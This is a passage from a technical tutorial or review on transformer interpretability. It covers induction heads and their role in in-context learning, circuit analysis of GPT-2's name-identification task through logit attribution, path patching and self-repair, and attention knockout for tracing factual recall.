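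In real models, a few heads score far above that level. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B. About 30 heads (3 percent), spread across many layers, scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reached 0.98.

Heads with similar prefix-matching scores can behave very differently on meaningful text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads that scored between 0.75 and 0.94. One copied repeated phrases word for word. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next. The third, given a list of invented phrases with numbered categories, such as a month followed by an animal, gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples of the correct category.

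Their copying scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.89, 0.20 and 0.69. The translation head had the low score. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers have to process its output further before it affects the prediction.

### A bump in the training loss

To connect induction heads with a model's wider abilities, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so the difference measures how much the longer context helps prediction.

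They studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers, at many points during training. In models with more than one layer, the benefit of context grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed at about that level. A benefit of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token about one and a half times the probability.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to show up as a bump in the overall training loss, a short stretch in which the loss fell faster than just before or after. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and context helped them much less.

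The predictions that changed were also the ones an induction head would affect. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it:

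new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the key at "Ruiz" would now contain part of the key of "Marta", so the model would no longer need a previous-token head. If induction heads produce the improvement, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models might show it sooner, and both of these happened.

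### Ablations and how far they reach

The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the benefit of context seemed to come from induction heads, since removing them greatly reduced it. Removing one of the other heads usually increased it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that this was because a model with worse general predictions has more to gain from copying.

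The main reported ablations removed one head's output but fixed every attention pattern to what it was in a normal run. This isolates the head's contribution to content but hides its effect on later attention patterns. The method can therefore make a previous-token head look unimportant, because the induction head still attends to the right place without it.

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their own evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it.

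| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The last column is weaker because they didn't run ablations on the large models and had only about 15 snapshots of each during training. They also considered a rival explanation, that the window may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. With the altered architecture, a one-layer model improved even though it can't combine heads across layers, which counts against this explanation for very small models. It doesn't rule out the explanation for a 40-layer model, which has many more ways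 to combine heads.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Most researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean few-shot learning. The prompt gives a few solved examples of a task, and the model has to solve another example of the same task. For instance, the model should answer "dry" when given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:".

An induction head may contribute little to this answer. It could attend to "cold" and "short", which followed earlier colons, but copying either would be wrong, and the correct answer, "dry", does not appear in the prompt. In a long article, names and phrases recur often, and copying them lowers the loss at later tokens. A head could therefore matter a lot for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used but very little for few-shot tasks.

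One of their own results already suggested that their measure differs from few-shot ability. After the bump, the measure was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, whereas few-shot ability grows with model size. Larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the measure only compares the 50th token with the 500th.

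Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot learning directly. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to label four letters as "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and as "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring induction heads with an average and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing random heads in the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

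| Change to the model | Alternating letters | Word pairs, two labels | Word pairs, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 99.4 | 78.3 |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7 | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5 | 69.4 | 40.8 |
| Induction pattern blocked in the top 3% | 58.7 | 82.2 | 45.2 |
| Random 3% of heads removed | 79.7 | 98.3 | 71.4 |

Guessing would score about 50 percent on the first two tasks and 25 percent on the third, so removing 3 percent of heads took the model close to chance on the letter task. The effects were similar on ordinary language tasks. When the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1 percent of heads cut the benefit of ten examples by 63.8 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent.

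Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment bears most directly on attention weights. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. This caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads caused. In a second model, InternLM2-20B, blocking caused a larger loss than removal. One possible reason is that softmax still makes a blocked head distribute all its attention, so the head adds content from the wrong positions instead of an average.

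On this evidence, the heads' attention to those positions matters for few-shot learning. But the experiment can't distinguish a head that copies a label from one that extracts other information from the same position.

### Function-vector heads

Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, identified heads whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task, such as translating a word, on a prompt without useful examples.

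Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head as follows:

1. They averaged the head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten correctly solved examples.
2. They shuffled the answers in those prompts, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
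3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced the head's output with the average, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

The function-vector score is the average rise over 37 tasks. It measures the effect of a head's output, whereas the induction score measures where the head attends.

The two tests pick out mostly different heads. In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the scores are related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score. Removing many induction heads will therefore tend to remove some function-vector heads as well.

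Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1 and 20 percent of heads without allowing for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. They then repeated the ablations for each kind, sparing heads that scored in the top 2 percent for the other kind. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

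In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of a longer context, measured by the loss at later tokens, more than removing function-vector heads did. This difference shrank in larger models. The two measures therefore reflect different abilities, and Yin and Steinhardt concluded that this explains most of the conflict with earlier work. They proposed calling the older measure the "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot learning.

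Their smallest models don't fit this account so well. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference about as little as removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues, however, got their causal evidence from small models. The studies differ in several ways, including that Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time with attention patterns held fixed, and that their clearest results came from models without MLPs. Neither study shows which difference explains the different results.

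### The remaining disagreement about few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so the two meanings of in-context learning don't explain the disagreement with their study. Yin and Steinhardt attribute it to overlap between the two kinds of heads, because the earlier study removed induction heads without checking whether they were also function-vector heads.

The choice of tasks may matter too. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the correct label always appears among the examples, so a model can find it by copying. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from a collection by Todd and colleagues, which includes capitalising a word and naming the next item in a series. In those tasks, the answer may not appear in the examples. An experiment that spared function-vector heads on the label tasks would help separate the two explanations.

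All such ablations are harder to interpret because they can damage the model as a whole. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, ran similar tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the single highest-scoring induction head had little effect. When they removed three or more, the share of patterned letter sequences that the model labelled correctly fell by more than 75 percentage points. But the model also produced broken outputs, so part of the fall may have occurred because it could no longer answer properly.

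Crosbie and Shutova would not have noticed this problem, because they took the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer. Their comparison with random heads shows that the top induction heads are unusually important to the model, but it is weaker evidence that they matter specifically because they recognise patterns.

### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

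They suggested that induction may be a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism. Consistent with this, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. However, some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Nobody has tested the idea directly, for example by suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

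Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt thought this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage. In either case, a head that scores low in the finished model may have scored high earlier in training.

### Training for the pattern

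If induction heads help a model learn from its prompt, training that encourages them might make the model better at it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted short snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of a snippet before each natural passage fell steadily from 50 percent at the start of training to zero by the end. For comparison, they trained other models on natural text alone, on snippets whose second half was reversed, and on a mixture of both kinds of snippet. They used the same amount of computation to train all models of the same size.

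They concluded that the snippets reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot learning. The claim about induction activity fits only the two smaller sizes, where high-scoring heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in the models trained on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had earlier and higher peaks, and 12 heads with a positive score, compared with 6 for the model trained on forward copies.

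The second part has better support. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed. On tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the model trained on natural text alone was clearly the best at the largest size. The snippets also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. At the largest size, perplexity was 14.9 with the snippets and 14.1 with natural text alone.

Sabry and Belz then tested whether the induction heads were "load-bearing", meaning that performance depended on them. They removed the top 2 percent of heads in each layer by induction score. No layer had more than 24 heads, so they removed one head from every layer, even where no head did much induction. The table shows the change in average accuracy on the tasks by Todd and colleagues, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.

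| Model size (parameters) | Training text | Top induction heads removed | Same number of random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural only | −22.6 | +17.0 |
| 0.13 billion | With forward copies | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | Natural only | −14.6 | −4.2 |
| 0.5 billion | With forward copies | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | Natural only | −19.5 | −4.0 |
| 1 billion | With forward copies | −14.5 | −2.6 |

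At every size, removing induction heads hurt models trained only on natural text the most. Sabry and Belz inferred that these models rely on a few essential induction heads, while training on the snippets produces spare ones that can replace each other. This is plausible for the smallest models, where induction heads appeared earlier with the snippets but mattered much less.

The evidence is weaker at the middle size. Removing induction heads reduced the natural-text model's performance by 10.4 points more than removing random heads did, but the difference was 14.1 points for the model trained on copies. The measurements also seem noisy, since removing random heads improved performance by 17 percent. The study didn't exclude function-vector heads from removal, so some of the drop may come from heads that do both jobs.

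Still, the smallest models show why an attention test can't replace an ablation. Training made the pattern appear earlier in the network, but it also made performance depend less on the heads that showed the pattern.

### What a high score supports

A high induction score justifies a firm, general claim about where a head attends, because it averages many attention weights over sequences the model could not have memorised. A single heatmap can't justify such a claim. If a head scores 0.9, we can predict where it will attend on a new sequence of repeated random tokens. The prediction is less certain on ordinary text, because the head may match words by meaning or category.

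A high prefix-matching score does not show that a head copies. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current one last time but makes other tokens more likely. Its attention plot could look just like an induction head's, although it has the opposite effect on the prediction. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone and acknowledged that the score is only a proxy, since confirming that a head is a true induction head requires analyzing its mechanism.

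The score also doesn't identify the circuit behind the pattern. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The later head uses that position, shifted forward by one, in its query to attend to the next token. In the example, the plot would still show a line from the second "Marta" to "Ruiz", but the earlier head would have attended to the first "Marta" from the second "Marta" instead of from "Ruiz".

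To claim that a model needs a head, researchers have to remove it and measure the behaviour they want to explain. They should also remove random heads from the same layers as a control, and leave in place any heads that also do something else relevant. Even then, a small effect is hard to interpret because other heads may compensate for the missing one. A low induction score doesn't show that a head is unimportant. In the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on heads that researchers would have to identify by their outputs.

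## Attributing an answer to particular heads: choosing a name in GPT-2

An induction score measures how a given head behaves on many inputs. To explain a particular answer, researchers instead start from the model's output and search for the heads that produced it. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

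Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification and built prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit (its output score before softmax) minus the repeated name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

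### Direct logit attribution

After the last layer, the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a fixed output vector for that token. The residual stream is the sum of everything the components have added, so the logit difference is also a sum, with one term per component. Direct logit attribution calculates the term for a single head:

contribution = o · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

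Here o is the head's output at the final position, and u_Mary and u_John are the output vectors of the two names. The final normalisation divides by a scale s, which we take from the actual run and hold fixed.

For an invented example, suppose that vectors have only two numbers, with u_Mary = (2, 1), u_John = (0, 2) and s = 1.

| Head | Output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Contribution to the difference |
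|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| B | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| C | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Head A shifts the prediction towards "Mary", and head B shifts it towards "John". Head C raises both names' scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, though it may help both names outscore other words. The contributions add up to 1.7, which makes "Mary" about 5.5 times as likely as "John".

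The method needs no intervention, but it detects only what a head adds directly to the output. A head that helps by changing what a later head does can score zero, and a head can get a large score without any real effect. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studied a first-layer head in a four-layer model. Six heads two layers later removed about 90 percent of its output from the residual stream by adding the opposite. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head still got a score for favouring "bottom" over "top". The score stayed the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the prompt to choose the word.

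### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to change only what one head, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. They paired each prompt with an altered version containing three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
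3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded query, key or value, and let everything after it respond normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with its normal value. A large drop means that the path matters.

The receiver can also be the model's output. The result then resembles direct logit attribution, except that it includes effects that pass through MLPs.

Like ordinary patching, path patching can miss heads that duplicate each other and anything the two prompts have in common. It also needs a suitable altered prompt, and some questions don't have one.

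### How GPT-2 picks the name

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model chooses the name in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both add information that the name is a repeat.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the final position.
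3. Name mover heads, also at "to", use the information in their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads in reverse order. They first patched the path from each head to the output and identified three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.) At the final position, these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

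Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four paths, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then searched for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. The induction heads depend on previous-token heads, as in the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described. But here the induction heads' output helps later heads avoid a name instead of predicting the token that followed it.

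Wang and colleagues left some of this account untested. They did not check the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads in detail, and they left all the MLPs in place. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first were removed.

### What the attention patterns showed

Attention patterns helped to sort heads and suggest what they do. Among the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues classified two as duplicate-token heads because they attended to the first "John", and two as induction heads because they attended to the token after it. For the name movers, the attention weight on a name also predicted how strongly the head promoted that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

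But two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way and lower the score of the name they attend to. Patching their paths to the output increased the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. An attention plot doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers a name's score, and it likewise doesn't identify the heads with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues found.

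The S-inhibition heads are even easier to misread. Patching shows that they make the model less likely to answer "John", even though at the final position they give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51. Much of the information they bring is also about the first "John", a position they do not attend to directly.

To find out what information these heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered prompts. Some alterations changed the repeated name, some swapped the positions of the two names, and some did both. The table shows the resulting logit difference, which is negative when "John" has the higher logit.

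| Name in the signal | Original position in the signal | Swapped position in the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the position alone gave "John" the higher logit, while swapping the name only halved the logit difference. The signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers therefore identifies the name to avoid mainly by its position. The plot correctly shows that these heads read from the second "John", but patching was needed to show that they mostly collect a pointer to another position in the sentence.

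### Heads that take over

To make sure they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, and other heads that had contributed little before now promoted "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to one of the occurrences of "John".

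This is an example of self-repair, in which other components make up for one that has been removed. Self-repair makes single ablations an unreliable measure of importance. A name mover looks unimportant because other heads replace it, and so does a backup head, because it does little until the name movers are gone.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect again on their own prompts. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also kept the backup heads from responding by holding their outputs at normal values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

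Gong and colleagues used this behaviour to search for backup heads. They removed each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when ranking by ordinary single ablation and 50 percent by chance. First removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, lowered the figure from 94 to 40 percent.

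The evidence that the method finds backups for other kinds of head is much weaker. Across 12 test cases, the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair it performed.

### How the repair works

Some of the repair comes from the negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses repetition. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it makes a second "love" less likely and so makes the correct word, "war", more likely. An ablation that kept only this behaviour preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect.

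In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and push it down. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the self-repair to this reduced suppression. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when they are not. How backup heads detect this copying is unclear. Removing the part of the name movers' signal that directly represents "Mary" as a prediction made little difference to most backup heads.

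The attention patterns of an intact model therefore show only where heads read under normal conditions. Some of these patterns change when an experimenter removes a head.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Another attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lowered the leading answer's score lowered it less.

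Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing it should lower the logit by 0.5, but if the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

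Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and its prediction improved. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the model repaired a fixed share of the damage.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from other heads or MLPs. Removing a head's output often makes the final residual stream vector shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this might account for about 30 percent of self-repair. But it is not the main cause in the name task. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of the growth in their effects.

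Researchers don't yet know why training produces self-repair. The model never loses a head in normal use, so compensating for a lost one has no obvious benefit.

### Testing the whole circuit

Including the backup and negative heads, the circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each head matters only at certain positions, and these pairs of head and position make up 1.1 percent of all such pairs in the model. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways.

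**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit can do the task without the other heads. The test replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three different names. The logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the performance. These averages still indicate that a name should come next, so the test measures how well the circuit chooses between two names, not how the model determines that it should output a name.

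**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the full model respond in the same way to damage. For a set of heads K within the circuit,

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, the circuit can be perfectly faithful. But removing that copy will disable the circuit and leave the model working. Incompleteness was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one role. A search for the worst case found sets with a score of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers could not explain them.

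**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. The paper tests each head after removing a set of other heads, chosen so that backups could not hide its effect. Removing any head then changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, though some heads barely exceeded that.

A circuit can be faithful to the full model and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit left out the backup and negative heads, and a few heads with less distinct attention patterns, but its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, quickly showed that it was incomplete. The search for the worst case found similarly large failures in both circuits.

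Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 percent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, it made this error 0.4 percent of the time. This supports the general account, although someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

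### Before or after "and"

The pointer to the first "John" was the least understood part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues expected it to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". They knew it didn't encode the name's absolute position, because adding text at the start of the prompt left the logit difference unchanged.

Later work with sparse dictionaries suggests a different answer. A sparse dictionary is a trained set of directions, called features, that describes each internal vector as a combination of a few of them. A dictionary applied to an attention layer containing an induction head revealed three features with a large effect on the choice of name. These features appeared to mark whether a repeated name first occurred before or after "and".

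The researchers tested this without the dictionary. They took the outputs of the two layers with induction heads from prompts that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". About 93 percent of the logit difference remained, measured against removing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43 percent remained. The model therefore seems to rely on the name's place in the phrase "Mary and John", not on a count of tokens. The induction head's attention pattern doesn't show this, because the head attends to the token after the first "John" in either case.

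### Different circuits for different prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over prompts in which the correct name came first ("Mary and John") and prompts in which it came second ("John and Mary"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. To explain why a head attends where it does, ACC++ splits the inputs to the head's attention score into small signals, each from one earlier component, and mathematically removes the most important ones until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

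In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. The groups shared many signals, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones in each. When the correct name came second, 9.9 attended to it because several heads had marked it as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about parallel structure. The two groups use many of the same heads, so a list of heads would not show this difference.

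This fits the finding about "and". It also changes the role of the S-inhibition heads, which seem to steer attention towards the correct name in one order and away from the repeated name in the other.

The grouping varies between models. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence template. In a multilingual model, they grouped first by name order and then by language, and the same heads often carried signals specific to English, Spanish, French or Portuguese. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) cites companion work in which different model families use different main attention patterns for the name task. An attention pattern that identifies the relevant heads in GPT-2 may therefore miss them in another model.

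The differences between circuits are better established than the descriptions of the signals. Another language model wrote those descriptions, and in a test, only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fitted better than chance. ACC++ also stops when it reaches an MLP, so it can't show what caused the MLP to send a signal. It selects signals by their effect on attention weights, so a signal it finds need not affect the answer much, although many did when Franco and colleagues removed them from the model.

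### Attribution without intervention

Path patching takes many runs and a carefully altered prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, propose a method called UNPACK that uses a single ordinary run. It extends direct logit attribution backwards through the model:

1. Calculate each component's direct contribution to the answer, called its credit.
2. At an attention head, divide the credit among the positions it read from. Each position's share depends on its attention weight and on how far its transformed value vector points in the relevant direction.
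3. Split each share equally between the head's query, key and value, and divide each third among the earlier components that produced it.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

UNPACK treats MLPs similarly, with neurons in place of positions. Throughout, it keeps the attention weights fixed at their values from the run. Unlike attention rollout, it accounts for the value vectors and follows the influences that determined where a head attended. The researchers chose the equal split between query, key and value, but they report that the results changed little under the alternatives they tried.

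Chen and colleagues compared their scores with ablation in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component influences later attention layers and later MLPs. Then they subtracted the component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the scores and the drop in prediction quality had average rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96. This is good evidence for the scores between components, but the comparison doesn't test the credit that UNPACK traces through a whole circuit.

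For that, they used 100 prompts from the name task. They started from a head in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed its query, key or value. The table shows where the expected heads ranked and how often they appeared at all.

| Connection | In the circuit? | Median rank | Found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | Yes | 1 | 100 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | Yes | 1 | 95 |
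| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads' values | Yes | 2 | 96 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | Yes | 3 | 98 |
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' keys | No | 10 | 48 |

UNPACK recovered the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, and it distinguished between a head's query and its key. However, these rankings leave out heads in the first layer, and some results get worse when those heads are included. Components in that layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even when no name was repeated. They seem to supply something constant that the model always uses, so their contribution is large but doesn't explain how the model chose "Mary".

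To separate the two kinds of contribution, Chen and colleagues compared the name prompts with matched prompts with three different names. Known circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. The drop was at most 19 points for other heads, and first-layer components appeared about as often as before. But this comparison requires the kind of altered prompt that UNPACK was meant to avoid, and the researchers had no suitable one for another task, in which the model must complete a date with a later year. They recommend using UNPACK to find likely routes and then testing them by intervention.

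## Blocking attention to locate where a fact is read

Path patching traces an answer through individual heads but needs a second, carefully matched prompt, while attention knockout needs only one. Knockout stops chosen positions in a text from attending to chosen others, usually in every head at once, and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Geva and colleagues introduced the method to study how language models complete factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

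The statement consists of a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by"). The model gives its answer at the last position, "by", so information about the subject has to reach that position through attention. If the last position reads the subject at certain layers, blocking its attention to the subject at those layers should make the correct answer less likely.

### The procedure

1. Collect prompts that the model completes correctly, and record the probability it gives each answer.
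2. Choose the target positions, which do the reading, and the source positions, which they will no longer be able to read. Geva and colleagues always used the last position as the target. As sources they used the subject's tokens, all the other tokens, or the last position itself.
3. Choose a window of consecutive layers around layer ℓ.
4. Run the model again. In every head of those layers, set the score between each target and each source to minus infinity before softmax, just as the mask does for later tokens, so that the attention weight is zero.
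5. Calculate the relative change in the answer's probability, where P is the probability in the normal run and P′ the probability in the blocked run:

   change = (P′ − P) / P

6. Move the window through the network and plot the change at each layer.

If blocking lowered the probability of "Apple" from 0.5 to 0.2, the change would be −60 percent.

### Rescaling the other weights

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so blocking one position raises the weights on all the others. This divides each remaining weight by one minus the weight removed. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we block the first, the other two become 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the head reads twice as much from each.

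Blocking a position therefore removes its contribution and amplifies the rest. Let a be the blocked weight, v the value at the blocked position and r the weighted average of the other values. Blocking changes the head's weighted sum from av + (1 − a)r to r, a difference of a(r − v). The table shows this difference for the three weights above, using invented numbers for how strongly the value at each position supports the answer.

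| Support at the three positions | Head's support before blocking | After blocking the first position |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 |

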